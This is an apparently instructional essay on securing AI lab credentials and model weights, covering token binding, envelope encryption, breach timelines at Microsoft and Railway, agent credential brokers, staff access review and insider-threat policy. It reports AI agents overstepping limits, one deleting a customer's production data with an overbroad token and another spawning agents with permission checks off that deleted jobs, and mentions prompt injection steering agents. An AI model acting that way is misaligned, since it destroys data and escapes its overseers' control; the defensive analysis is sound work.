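Cutting the lifetime to five minutes shortens only the second term. It also means that a token service outage longer than five minutes would stop every program. An hour is a reasonable compromise for most jobs. The few roles that can read weights justify a shorter lifetime, with programs that renew their tokens several times an hour.

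### Tokens tied to a device, and sessions that outlive a key

Most tokens work for anyone who presents them, like cash. Tying a token to a device makes it more like a bank card with a PIN:

1. The device creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one in a security chip.
2. The token service puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token.
3. The device signs each request, including the address it is going to and the time.
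4. The receiving service checks that signature against the fingerprint, and refuses the request if they don't match.

DPoP, an internet standard from 2023, works roughly this way. Another method ties the token to a certificate that the device presents when it opens an encrypted connection. In either case, a thief who finds the token in a log can't use it. A thief who controls the device can still use the token by having the device sign requests, but only while that control lasts.

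Revoking a key does not always end the access obtained with it. On AWS, a program can use an access key to take on a role, and the resulting session lasts until it expires, up to 12 hours later, even if an administrator deletes the key in the first minute. On Google Cloud, tokens already produced with a service account's key also keep working after the key is deleted. Disabling the whole service account stops access at once, but, as EconoTimes' *Railway Issues Guidance for Potentially Exposed Google Cloud Keys* (2026) notes, it interrupts every workload that uses the account. AWS has a narrower option, which lets an administrator deny every session of a role that began before a chosen time. The lab's programs recover when they fetch new tokens. Auditors should rehearse ending sessions this way, because in a real theft the person who deletes the key will probably believe that the thief's access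 has ended.

Credential audits often miss connected applications. Many companies let outside applications into their accounts through OAuth, the standard behind the buttons that ask a user to "allow access". Trend Micro, a security company, describes how a compromised OAuth application gave an intruder long-lived access to internal systems at Vercel, a web-hosting company. The access did not depend on a password, so changing passwords would not have ended it, and a list of only passwords and access keys would not have included the application's credential. Trend Micro's corrected timeline dates the first compromise to February 2026 and puts the intruder's stay at about two months.

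Replacing most of the credentials after a break-in can be nearly as bad as replacing none. Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, had a minor breach in late February 2026 and did not finish replacing its credentials. According to Unit 42, TeamPCP took advantage of this on March 19 to take over a service account and point 76 of the 77 version labels on one of Trivy's tools to malicious code. Anyone who then fetched the tool under one of those labels got that code.

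### Keys that never leave the service

Some keys have to be long-lived because the data or signatures that depend on them are. A key management service can keep these keys in hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that create and use keys internally. An attacker who takes over a program with permission to use a key can make the same requests as the program while that permission lasts, but can't copy the key and keep using it afterward.

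Sending terabytes of weights through such a module would be too slow. The usual solution is envelope encryption, which AWS's storage service also uses for files. An ordinary data key *D* encrypts the weights, and the module's master key *M* encrypts only *D*.

Railway's *Upgrading 3 Million Variables to Envelope Encryption*, a post from before the breach, explains why the company adopted envelope encryption. Railway stores its customers' environment variables, which are settings that often include API keys and database passwords. It used to send each variable to Google's key management service separately, at about 20 milliseconds a call, and some deployments had hundreds of variables. After the change, each customer environment, such as production or testing, had one data key, so a deployment needed only one call. Railway's use of the key service fell tenfold.

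Having many data keys does not stop a thief who can ask the service to decrypt any of them. Railway counted it as a security gain that a brute-force attack on one environment would no longer expose the others, but the gain is small because nobody is likely to guess a 256-bit key. Real separation comes from permissions. For example, each group of customers can have its own master key, with a short list of identities that may use it. A lab can do the same with its models. The role that runs the public chatbot should be able to decrypt the weights of only the models it serves.

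With envelope encryption, replacing *M* takes little computation, because the service only has to encrypt the small data keys again. But a thief who has already obtained *D* can still decrypt the weights. To prevent this, the lab has to encrypt the weights again with a new data key and delete the old files, and even this doesn't protect any copies the thief has already made.

A lab should give the right to administer a key and the right to use it to different identities. An administrator can disable the key, schedule its deletion and edit the policy that lists who may use it, while a user can decrypt or sign. The engineer who manages the key to the weights then can't use it to read them, and a hijacked training job can't lock the lab out of its own models. However, an administrator who can edit the key's policy can add themselves to the list of users. The lab can require a second person to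 approve such edits, or at least set an alarm on every one. Deletion also needs care, because data becomes unreadable once its master key is gone. AWS makes customers wait at least seven days after they request a deletion before it deletes the key.

Sharing one data key among many files also makes the log of master-key use less precise, as AWS's cost-saving setting does. Using a separate data key for each model, or for each large piece of a model, makes the log more useful.

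### What an old signing key cost Microsoft

In May and June 2023, hackers read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. They downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. Microsoft, which ran the email service, calls the group Storm-0558 and regards it as a Chinese espionage operation. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intrusion was preventable. The hackers had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts, which let them make their own tokens.

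Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. Its identity system for business customers replaced signing keys automatically, but staff replaced the consumer system's keys by hand and infrequently. In 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to that manual work, they stopped replacing the consumer keys altogether. Microsoft had no alert to notify the responsible teams of the age of active keys.

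The key should have worked only for consumer email in any case. At customers' request, Microsoft had begun listing the active signing keys of its consumer and business systems at one shared address. But it had not adequately updated the software libraries that services use to check tokens, so some services did not distinguish between the two sets of keys. Business email accepted tokens signed with a consumer key because it verified the signature but did not properly check the issuer. This gave the hackers access to essentially any mailbox on the service.

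Short token lifetimes did not stop Storm-0558, because the group could sign a new token whenever one expired. If Microsoft had retired the signing key on schedule in March 2021, the key could not have signed a working token in May 2023, even if the group had stolen it before its retirement. Storm-0558 was inside Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021, and Microsoft suspects, though it has no direct evidence, that this break-in led to the 2023 one. If the group took the key then, Microsoft should already have retired it.

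The group got into the network in 2021 by capturing an employee's authentication token on a compromised device and replaying it. A token tied to the device would not have worked on any other machine. But the hackers already controlled the device, so they could perhaps still have worked through it, though more slowly.

Nobody outside the group knows how it got the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses but had not confirmed any of them when the Board finished its review. In September 2023 Microsoft said publicly that the most likely source was a crash dump, a file of memory contents that a failing computer saves. It never found a dump containing the key, and took six months to correct the statement. If the key had existed only inside a hardware module, the hackers would have had to send their forgeries to Microsoft's equipment for signing, which could have left a record.

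An audit could also have caught the forgeries by comparing the tokens that services reported accepting with the identity system's record of the tokens it had issued. Microsoft used the same logic in its investigation. Once it had taken the key out of service, its own systems no longer signed with it, so every use of the key was hostile, and the hackers' continued attempts helped Microsoft trace them. Microsoft also had to clear stored data in several other systems to cancel credentials derived from the stolen key.

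Microsoft responded with the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide programme. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce (2024), who sat on the Board, reported seeing "significant effort" by Microsoft to improve its basic security. In a September 2024 progress report, Microsoft said that it now generated, stored and automatically replaced the signing keys for both its consumer and business systems in a managed hardware-module service. This addresses both the age of the keys and the ease of copying them, but the evidence is Microsoft's own account.

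### How an attacker got from one build to Railway's customers' keys

Railway runs other companies' applications, so it holds their secrets. In under a day, the attacker who broke in on October 20, 2026, got from a single customer build to a machine that could decrypt those secrets. The company's *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes the first half of the attack in detail. All times are UTC.

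Railway ran builds for several customers on the same virtual machine, where they were supposed to be isolated from each other. At 07:28 the attacker used an unknown flaw to read files on that machine and found a credential that Railway's build servers used to store finished software. Most of the internal systems the attacker tried it on refused it, but Railway's task-scheduling system, which ran on a program called Temporal, accepted it as coming from a trusted client.

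The build credential should not have worked there, but cloud policies would not have revealed the problem because an application inside Railway's network controlled access. An auditor would have had to try the credential on every internal service and note which ones accepted it, as the attacker did.

Temporal kept records of past builds, including customers' variables, and the attacker read the records of 353 builds. Each record also held a GitHub token that could read only one repository, so Railway was already issuing narrow tokens in one part of the system. The build credential was much broader and could fetch stored snapshots of the code behind builds, which Railway kept to speed up later builds. The snapshot from a build of Railway's own support site contained the company's main code repository. A token limited to one build's own snapshot would have stopped the attacker at that point.

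An engineer received an alert about odd requests to the store of finished software at 13:58, six and a half hours after the break-in. Railway halted builds at 17:03 and replaced the credential at 17:28, ten hours after the break-in. A one-hour token might not have helped much during that time, because the attacker could perhaps have repeated the escape in a new build and collected a new token. Closing that route required fixing the flaw.

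Railway believed that it had contained the attack and turned builds back on, not yet knowing that the attacker had a copy of the code. The copy showed how Railway's internal systems fitted together, and the attacker would still know this after the stolen credential was replaced. According to iTnews, the attacker found a misconfigured identity binding in the deployment pipeline, the system that puts new software into service. Antipov (2026), in *$740 тыс. за чужие ИИ-запросы*, describes it as a fault in the rules for trusting OIDC statements. The cloud gave the attacker temporary access, as it would to an approved program.

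So Railway's defences failed when the exchange issued a short-lived token to the attacker, without any stolen long-lived cloud key. The short life made no difference, because the attacker used the token to get an SSH key, a longer-lasting credential for logging in to servers.

The attacker used the SSH key to enter a management server and found what was needed to decrypt customers' variables there. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* adds that the attacker also reached credentials for the production database that held the encrypted variables. Between 04:42 and 07:14 on October 21, the attacker sent requests to the key management service, and database logs show queries for variables whose names suggested they were keys for AI providers. Railway removed the attacker at 09:24, about 26 hours after the first exploit.

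As far as anyone has reported, the key service's master key never leaked. For two and a half hours, the service carried out decryption requests from a machine that appeared to be authorised. An audit listing every identity able to decrypt customers' variables would have included the management server, and somebody could have asked whether it needed that access to every customer at once. A limit on the rate of decryption might also have helped. Railway says at most about 100,000 workspaces were affected, and one request for each would have averaged about 11 requests a second over that period.

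| Weakness | Check that would probably have found it |
|---|---|
| Temporal accepted the build credential | Present each credential to every internal service and record which ones accept it |
| The build credential could fetch other builds' code | Compare what one build needs with what the credential can read |
| The identity binding let in the wrong program | Compare each trust rule with the program it is meant for, then test it from another one |
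| A management server could decrypt customers' variables | List every identity that can use the decryption key, and ask why |

Antipov reports that the logs show which environments the attacker may have decrypted but not which values. That would follow from Railway's use of a single data key for each environment, since one log entry then covers every variable in it. Railway therefore couldn't tell most customers exactly what they had lost. In the company's first notice, *Security Disclosure*, Cooper (2026) advised all users to replace every secret they had stored with Railway and said that the company had asked AI providers to revoke the keys. The notice also said that Railway had paused deployments, so customers couldn't release new versions of their applications. A lab that stores secrets with an outside platform should be able to replace them even when the platform isn't working.

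The stolen keys were used to run up about $740,000 in AI charges. Railway believes the thieves sold the keys to people who wanted to train copies of commercial models on the models' answers. Its report describes the defence as a "contest of agent speed" against an attacker who used AI models without their safety restrictions, but iTnews notes that Railway did not publish the evidence for this.

### AI agents as holders of credentials

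An AI agent is a program in which a model chooses its own next steps, such as running commands or calling outside services. The agent needs access to do useful work, and the easy way to provide it is to leave a key where the agent can read it. This is riskier than giving the same key to an ordinary program, because nobody can list in advance what the agent will do. The agent may also follow instructions hidden in a web page or file, or print the key into a log.

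In the simplest kind of failure, a token with too much permission causes damage without any attacker. SecurityV0 (2026), an unsigned site that analyses security incidents, describes a case in which a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted a customer's data on Railway. The agent used a token issued for managing web addresses. At the time, Railway's account tokens carried full permission over the whole account, so this one could also delete storage volumes, in production as well as in testing. Railway has since changed the deletion command to take effect after a delay, which gives the owner time to object but does not address how much a token can do.

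Narrow tokens address this more directly. Attribit, which promotes identity software for agents, argues that an agent sent to check the settings of a test system should get a short-lived token that can read that system and nothing else. The permissions for a task can come from three sources:

token for the task = (what the person may do) ∩ (the ceiling for agents) ∩ (what the task needs)

Suppose a researcher who may read and delete evaluation results asks an agent to summarise last week's. The agent's token can only read, because the task doesn't require deletion, and the lab may also forbid agents to delete results. Deciding what a task needs is difficult because a person or program has to do it before the task starts, and a lab whose agents are often refused access will be tempted to make the tokens broader. If the agent drafts its own list of permissions, the effective limit becomes whatever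 the lab allows agents to do.

With a broker, the agent need not hold the service's key at all:

1. The agent sends the broker a request, such as "fetch this file", with a token that identifies the agent and its task.
2. The broker looks up the person who assigned the task and checks the request against the lab's rules.
3. If the rules call for approval, the broker holds the request until a person decides.
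4. The broker adds the real key, makes the call and returns the answer without the key.

A hidden instruction can't make the agent reveal a key it has never seen, but it can make the agent ask the broker for something harmful that the rules allow, so the rules need to be as narrow as a good token's permissions. Kelly, writing for Waxell, a company that sells such a broker, acknowledges that it checks whether an action needs a person's approval and has it, not whether the action is safe. Kelly also acknowledges that the broker doesn't cover calls that bypass it, such as those from an agent with its own key or a process inside a build machine. In the break-in at Hugging Face, agents used credentials they had found in public, and those calls would have bypassed a broker on the agents' side unless the lab had also blocked every other route to the internet. An audit of a broker should therefore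 start by scanning the agents' machines for keys and trying to reach an outside service directly.

Agents also complicate the audit log. If an agent uses a researcher's credential, the log shows the researcher deleting a file that the researcher may never have heard of. If all agents share one service account, the log doesn't show which agent acted or who asked it to. A useful record has separate fields for the person, the agent, the task and any approval. OAuth's token exchange standard already provides fields for the person and the program acting on that person's behalf. The cloud's own log may keep only one of these two fields, so the lab has to check that both reach the service that holds the weights.

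The broker that Kelly describes links every call to a real user and records the call, the decision and the rules behind it, but not the call's content. This keeps customers' data and stray secrets out of the log. It also means an investigator can see that an agent sent a message to an outside service on a researcher's behalf, but not whether the message contained part of the lab's training code.

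## Limiting and reviewing staff access

Narrowly scoped tokens and well-guarded keys do little to stop an engineer who misuses properly granted access, or an intruder who controls that engineer's laptop. To limit the harm, a lab has to minimize how many people hold each kind of access, limit how long they hold it, and decide who else must approve it. This is manageable in a company of 30 people who all know each other, but with 2,000 engineers, many requests come from strangers and there are too many permissions for anyone to check carefully.

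### Roles, compartments and temporary grants

If managers hand out permissions one at a time, every engineer ends up with a different set and nobody can say what the right set would be. A large lab therefore starts with the job. Each job, such as inference engineer or data engineer, gets a role holding the permissions that everybody in that job needs. Compartments then divide the lab's assets by project or by type, so that an inference engineer who works on one model can use the role's permissions on that model only. Temporary grants cover whatever is left:

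access now = (the role's permissions ∩ the person's compartments) ∪ temporary grants still in force

Anthropic (2026), the lab that makes the Claude models, describes an October 2024 plan for limiting staff access. The plan has several clearance levels, permissions for each role, and compartments for different types of asset, including model weights and training techniques. It also gives researchers tools that don't require direct access to the weights. Compartments matter most for things a person can memorise, such as a model's architecture, because revoking permissions doesn't remove what someone already knows.

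Temporary grants, or just-in-time access, suit permissions that people rarely need. An engineer who debugs a live model ten times a year, for four hours each time, uses the permission for 40 of the year's 8,760 hours. A thief who takes over the engineer's account could use a permanent permission at any time. If the permission were granted only for each repair, the thief would find it off 99.5% of the time and have to request it, which would give somebody a chance to notice. Anthropic's *Frontier model security* (July 2023) recommends that nobody have persistent access to production-critical environments, and that anyone who needs access give a coworker a business reason and receive it for a limited time. Anthropic argued that large technology companies already worked this way and that small labs could too.

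### Moves, departures and emergencies

An engineer who has changed teams three times may hold the permissions of four teams, because people complain about missing access but not about old access that remains. To avoid this, the lab can tie access to the personnel record. When the record changes, software schedules the old role for removal, perhaps two weeks later so that the engineer can hand over unfinished work. The previous manager has to renew any access that must last longer.

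Labs need to remove departing employees' access faster. A lab with 2,000 engineers that loses 15% of them a year has 300 departures. If removing access takes five days on average, about four former employees still have access at any given time (300 × 5 ÷ 365). Software can close a person's own account within minutes, but they may also have created keys for a service account, connected outside applications, or learned a shared team password. The lab should therefore cancel the credentials it issued to the person and replace any others they could read.

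Some failures can't wait for an approver to wake up, so on-call engineers can take on an emergency role without asking first. Doing so sets off an alarm and starts a detailed recording, and the access ends automatically after about an hour. On the next working day, someone who was not involved compares what the engineer did with what the failure required. The role should allow engineers to restart services and restore backups but not to copy weights to a new place, since otherwise an insider could steal a model by declaring an emergency. The lab should also count how often engineers use the role, because if they use it every week, the ordinary process is too slow and they are working around it.

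### Who can change the controls

An approval rule depends on the software that enforces it. The service that handles access requests can grant access to the model weights, so an engineer who can release a new version of that service can give anyone access. Someone who can edit the list of approvers can add an accomplice, and someone who can turn off the audit log can hide either action. No one person should be able to both change a control and approve the change.

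The search for escalation paths can test this. The auditor adds the approval service, the list of approvers, the log and the code that defines them to the graph as sensitive resources, then searches from each engineer. Any path to one of these resources that an engineer can complete without another person's action is a finding, even if that engineer is the head of security.

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic's account of the security it introduced with Claude Opus 4, describes stricter rules for code repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure. Some changes need extra reviews, every commit must be cryptographically signed, and a named team must own the critical files. Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. This saves time, but if an AI agent wrote the change, the same model may be reviewing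 its own work and miss the same problems. When review serves as a control on access to weights, a model's review is a useful extra check but shouldn't replace review by a second person.

### Eighty thousand lines to review

Even a good design needs a periodic review by managers. Suppose each of the lab's 2,000 engineers has 40 entitlements, an entitlement being one permission or group membership that a reviewer must confirm or reject. The review then has

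2,000 × 40 = 80,000 lines

At ten seconds a line, reviewing 80,000 lines of access takes 222 hours. Split among 200 managers with ten engineers each, that is 400 lines and a little over an hour per manager. But ten seconds is only enough to read a name such as "ml-store-reader-2" and click "approve". Finding out what the name means and asking whether the engineer still uses it might take two minutes, or 2,667 hours in total, which is more than one person's working year. Quarterly reviews would take four times that each year. Rejecting a line by mistake also breaks somebody's work, while approving one by mistake has no visible effect, so a busy manager will approve everything.

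Anthropic's February 2026 risk report gives some direct evidence of this habit of careless approval at an AI lab. It says that when the company's coding assistant asks staff to approve a command, their review seems weak against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant. Anthropic thinks this is probably because nearly all such reviews turn up nothing malicious, so people stop being careful. Most users had also chosen to approve some kinds of action automatically. Those staff were checking commands, but a manager reviewing 400 harmless-looking entitlements is in much the same position.

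Usage records can shorten the list of entitlements. In a hypothetical but plausible case, each engineer has 40 entitlements, of which 25 come from the job's role and 15 were added individually.

| Group of lines | Before | What the lab does | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| From job roles | 50,000 | Reviews each of 60 role definitions once, with 25 entitlements each | 1,500 |
| Individual additions, unused for a set period | 20,000 | Withdraws them on trial, with easy restoration | 0 |
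| Individual additions in use | 10,000 | Asks the manager about each one | 10,000 |
| Total | 80,000 | | 11,500 |

At a minute per line, reviewing the shorter list takes 192 hours, slightly less than the rubber-stamped version took, and each line gets six times as long. Each manager reviews 50 lines, all of them exceptions to what the job normally requires.

Usage records won't expose an engineer secretly copying research documents, because the copying makes the permission look needed. Comparing people in the same job helps a little, since software can flag the one data engineer among 40 who reads evaluation results. But the comparison won't help if the whole team has access and only one member abuses it.

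The lab can check whether managers read the entitlements they review by planting wrong ones in the list. If it plants 40 and managers reject ten, they are catching about a quarter of the errors. If they also rejected 100 entitlements that were not planted, the list probably contained about 400 that they should have rejected, of which about 300 remain. This estimate is rough because planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, but it is more informative than a report that managers completed 100% of their reviews.

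### Two-party control and its arithmetic

For the most sensitive assets a lab can require a second person at the moment of access instead of months later. Under the system that Anthropic described in May 2025, an employee who needs access to model weights goes through these steps:

1. The employee authenticates with a physical security key, a small device that a thief can't copy over the internet.
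2. The employee gives a reason for the request.
3. A second person authorises it at the time.
4. The access expires automatically after a limited period.

Anthropic argued that limiting staff access makes it less likely that one compromised account will expose the model weights and leaves fewer accesses to monitor. It also listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls as remaining work, so some of its controls had exceptions at the time.

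Anthropic's February 2026 report extends the second approval to other sensitive resources, though it redacts a footnote about this. The report also lists hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud identities, and rules that reject operations on sensitive resources from outside approved network locations, even with valid credentials. Two-party approval was still on the list in August, according to a security blog's summary, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). By then, Anthropic had redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls listed, without identifying which six. The redactions keep useful details from attackers, but they also prevent outsiders from knowing how often an engineer may skip the second approver.

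How much protection the second person adds depends on who chooses that person. Suppose everybody on a team of 50 has a 1% chance of being compromised, either because they work for the attacker or because the attacker controls their account and security key. An attacker who already controls one member needs a second. If *n* colleagues are allowed to approve, the chance that at least one of them is compromised is

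1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

| Who may approve | Chance that the attacker has the approval needed |
|---|---|
| One fixed person | 1% |
| Any one of three people on a rota | 3% |
| Any one of 49 colleagues | 39% |
| Any two of 49 colleagues | 9% |

Letting engineers choose any of 49 colleagues as their approver is convenient, but it is 39 times as risky as having a fixed approver. Requiring two approvals from those 49 is still riskier than requiring one from a rota of three. A fixed approver will sometimes be away, so a small rota from another team is probably the best compromise. If the lab wants a larger pool, software can pick the approver at random. If one of the 49 is compromised, each request then has a 2% chance of reaching that person, and the honest colleagues who receive the other requests may question them.

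The calculation treats compromises as independent, which they often aren't. Friends can plan a theft together, and one poisoned software package can infect a whole team's laptops. It also assumes that honest approvers refuse bad requests. If an honest approver passes a share *q* of them, a bad request sent to a fixed approver succeeds with probability

0.01 + 0.99 × *q*

With *q* at 30%, the result is 31%, nearly all of it from carelessness. An attacker who can choose the approver will pick the one most likely to approve without checking. So the lab should reduce *q* first. It can send approvers occasional false requests, just as it planted wrong entitlements, and ask them to confirm unusual requests with the requester by voice before approving.

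Approvals also take time. If 100 people each make two requests a day and the approver spends five minutes on each, approvals take about 17 hours a day. If all 2,000 engineers made requests at that rate, approvals would take about 42 people working full time, and the reviews would be poor. Two-party control is therefore practical only for assets that few people need to access.

### How many people may reach the weights

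RAND's SL3 benchmark limits that number according to what people can do with the weights. The last column uses the same 1% chance of compromise.

| Kind of access | Most people allowed | Share of 2,000 engineers | Chance that at least one is compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through an interface that limits output | 100 | 5% | 63% |
| Direct, in an isolated environment | 50 | 2.5% | 39% |
| Able to copy the weights | 20 | 1% | 18% |

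A lab that meets all three caps should still expect that somebody with access may be compromised. The caps help because the largest group can do the least. If an interface limits each person to one gigabyte a day, a thief with one account would need 27 years to extract a ten-terabyte model. A thief with all 100 accounts would need 100 days, so the interface also needs a limit on the total.

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to model weights. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless the lab cuts that number aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. They also disagreed about limits on output, which some considered an excellent tool with little disruption to legitimate work and others considered ineffective and harmful. RAND did not settle either dispute, but it argued that better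 interfaces make cutting access less disruptive, because most uses of a model don't require a person to read the weights freely. For instance, a researcher who studies a model's internal calculations could send a program to a server that holds the weights and get back only the measurements. The lab would have to build and maintain that server, which sometimes wouldn't support unusual research questions.

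An auditor can compare a lab with RAND's caps by counting everyone whose effective permissions give them access to the weights by any path, including administrators and people who can change the code of a job that reads the weights. This count is usually higher than the number of people on the official list. It should also include people who can request temporary access, in a separate column.

### Which insiders a lab promises to stop

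Anthropic's own standard for protecting weights has excluded some of these people since May 2025. The standard belongs to AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a tier of Anthropic's own that is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of insider by access and not by skill:

- A "basic" insider has no access, persistent or temporary, to systems that process model weights. The standard covers this person.
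- A "sophisticated" insider has persistent access to such systems or can request temporary access. The standard does not cover this person.

By that definition, anyone who can file a request under the two-party system is a sophisticated insider, regardless of skill. The system may well stop some of these people, but Anthropic doesn't promise that it will.

Until that month the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, explains why. The standard then mainly addressed the danger that large numbers of people might use an unguarded model to make weapons. Anthropic thought this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the model's safeguards than from theft, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not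 change the risk much. When it announced the new protections, Anthropic nonetheless promised to keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

A commenter on the discussion site LessWrong pointed out a gap in the argument. Criminal groups, which the standard does cover, typically break in by hacking an insider and using that person's access. If the standard gives no assurance about what the insider's account can do, it gives less assurance about criminals too. Anthropic could answer that its second approver, hardware keys and network rules are meant to make a stolen account less useful to an attacker than a willing employee. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer the objection.

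A longer dispute concerned people who don't work for Anthropic at all. Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued there in November 2025, when Microsoft began offering Claude, that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy. The argument ran as follows:

1. The policy promises strong protection against corporate espionage teams.
2. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in their data centres, so copies of the weights are on their machines.
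3. With a senior executive's backing, an espionage team at one of these companies could get physical access to the machines and extract the weights.
4. "Insider" naturally means an employee or contractor of Anthropic, so the exclusion for insiders doesn't apply to the cloud companies' staff.

Habryka did not think such a theft was likely. He estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. The complaint was that the policy promised something Anthropic could not deliver.

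Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends its ASL-3 protections to all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May change dealt with the concern. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, took "insider" to include people at partner companies who have authorised access to the weights, citing a US government definition of insider threats. Karnofsky believed that Anthropic was well protected against partners' staff who can reach the machines but lack that authorisation, though this was an impression and Karnofsky had not personally reviewed the matter. When pressed on the wording, which refers to access to *systems that process* weights, Karnofsky was not sure why Anthropic had written it that way and offered to push for a clearer version.

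The number of people excluded depends heavily on the wording. Habryka expected the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people and thought that Karnofsky's reading could cover 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access. Another commenter argued that physical attacks are harder than Habryka supposed, because Amazon designed its servers so that no employee, whatever their privileges, can read a customer's data, and an outside security firm found no gaps in that claim. Habryka answered that attackers have a long history of extracting secrets from hardware in their possession, and that Anthropic's paper on securing data centres implied that they were not yet secure enough.

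Habryka reads the policy more accurately, since it lists "internal employees" as a threat and covers partners under another heading, which doesn't suggest that a cloud company's executive is an insider. Anthropic has the stronger case on substance, because its May 2025 report requires partners to have equivalent controls, including insider-threat protections, audit logs and approval for access to model deployments. A lab that rents its computers has few alternatives to relying on its partner's controls, except hardware that keeps the weights encrypted even while in use.

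Anthropic kept the exclusion when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. In its risk report that month, it placed sophisticated insiders out of scope, using the same definition, and explained that defending against them needs more investment than the company had achieved. The August report kept them out of scope, and rud.is reports Anthropic's view that no leading AI developer yet meets the higher bar. Anthropic's current policy, in force since July 2026, addresses them in one place. It recommends that, once AI can automate most AI research, developers should be able to argue that even malicious insiders with the greatest access, including the chief executive, could do little more to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic directs this recommendation at the whole industry and declines to commit to it alone.

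### Four cases and the checks that would have caught them

Recent cases suggest that the excluded group deserves attention, though none of them involved a theft of weights.

In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the Justice Department, Ding took more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and computing systems between 2022 and 2023 and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Ding copied text from company files into a notes application on a company laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them, according to the indictment. A colleague later scanned Ding's badge at a Google office, which made it look as if Ding was there and not in China.

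xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025. It alleged that Li had copied confidential files from a company laptop to personal storage shortly before resigning to join OpenAI, and had renamed files and deleted logs to hide it. By xAI's account, it discovered the copying more than two weeks later, when it reviewed logs from its security software. These are one side's allegations.

The other two cases come from Anthropic's August 2026 report. In the first, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in the platform they worked on to obtain an API key, which let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes, but the route had been open for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor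 chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the second, as rud.is recounts it, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted many other jobs. Anthropic did not log this employee's use of AI, so it found out only because the jobs disappeared. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this.

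| Case | What a review of permissions would have shown | What could have caught it sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Ding | An engineer with access that fitted the job | Alerts on uploads to personal accounts; comparing badge records with where the engineer logged in |
| Li (alleged) | The same | Same-day review of copying from laptops to personal storage |
| Vendor contractors | Nothing, if the review covered only employees; the key's own permissions would have shown access to models that the work did not need | Listing every model that the platform's key could reach |
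| Unlogged agents | An employee with access to the cluster, but not the agents acting with that access | Logging all agents on the cluster; refusing agents that skip permission checks |

Compartments might have reduced how much Ding could read, but two-party control over weights would have made no difference, because Ding took documents. Promptly removing access on departure would not have helped in either case. Prosecutors dated Ding's uploads to many months before he resigned, and xAI dated the copying to before Li resigned. A lab that checks what someone has copied only after they resign will usually be late, so the review on departure should go back at least several months.

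The simplest remedy for the two Anthropic cases is to widen the access review to include contractors at suppliers, the keys their tools use, and agents that staff start. The review should also list any exemption from logging as an entitlement with an owner, a reason and an expiry date. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, but according to rud.is, its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee and every use on sensitive clusters.

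### The cost to research and to staff trust

The experts RAND interviewed about its two highest security levels disagreed most about measures that would do great harm to productivity, collaboration and culture, and their estimates of that harm varied widely. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a project to simulate, on a small scale, how its main work would proceed under extreme security, with isolated networks and few remote connections, and how productivity would change. Anthropic moved the first deadline from May to September 2026 to free staff for more immediate security work, and after early discussions it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two. By October it had built prototype environments and run real workloads in them. Anthropic (2026) now plans to run some of its models in isolated environments soon, but the October update gives no figure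 for the lost productivity.

Compartments have a drawback that is harder to measure, because a researcher who never hears of another team's result can't build on it or find mistakes in it. They can also weaken oversight of the lab. Anthropic used to promise its unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. Since July 2026 it has promised them to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a version with minimal redactions, because some of the contents are too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. This is a sensible way to protect secrets, but it leaves fewer people able to object if a report's reasoning is bad.

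Staff may also resent being treated as suspects, especially as monitoring expands. By January 2027 Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for signs of trouble, including worrying behaviour by staff. Anthropic also lets employees report breaches of its safety policy anonymously. An employee gathering documents for such a report looks much like one gathering them for a competitor, and a complete record of everybody's activity could reveal who sent the report. A lab can keep the reporting channel out of the monitored systems and require two people, one of them from outside the security team, to agree before anyone opens an individual's records. It should apply the same rules to executives, because engineers will find it easier to accept a second approver on their own requests if the chief executive needs one too.

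## Watching how credentials are used and cutting off misuse

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, disclosed in August that a thief had stolen one of its API keys in March and used it for three weeks before anybody noticed. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an intruder who went from a leaked key to administrator rights over an organisation's cloud account in eight minutes. Both intruders had valid credentials, so they could be detected only by how they used them. A lab therefore needs a log that records the right events, software that picks out the suspicious ones, and a way to cut off the credential quickly.

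### What the audit log records

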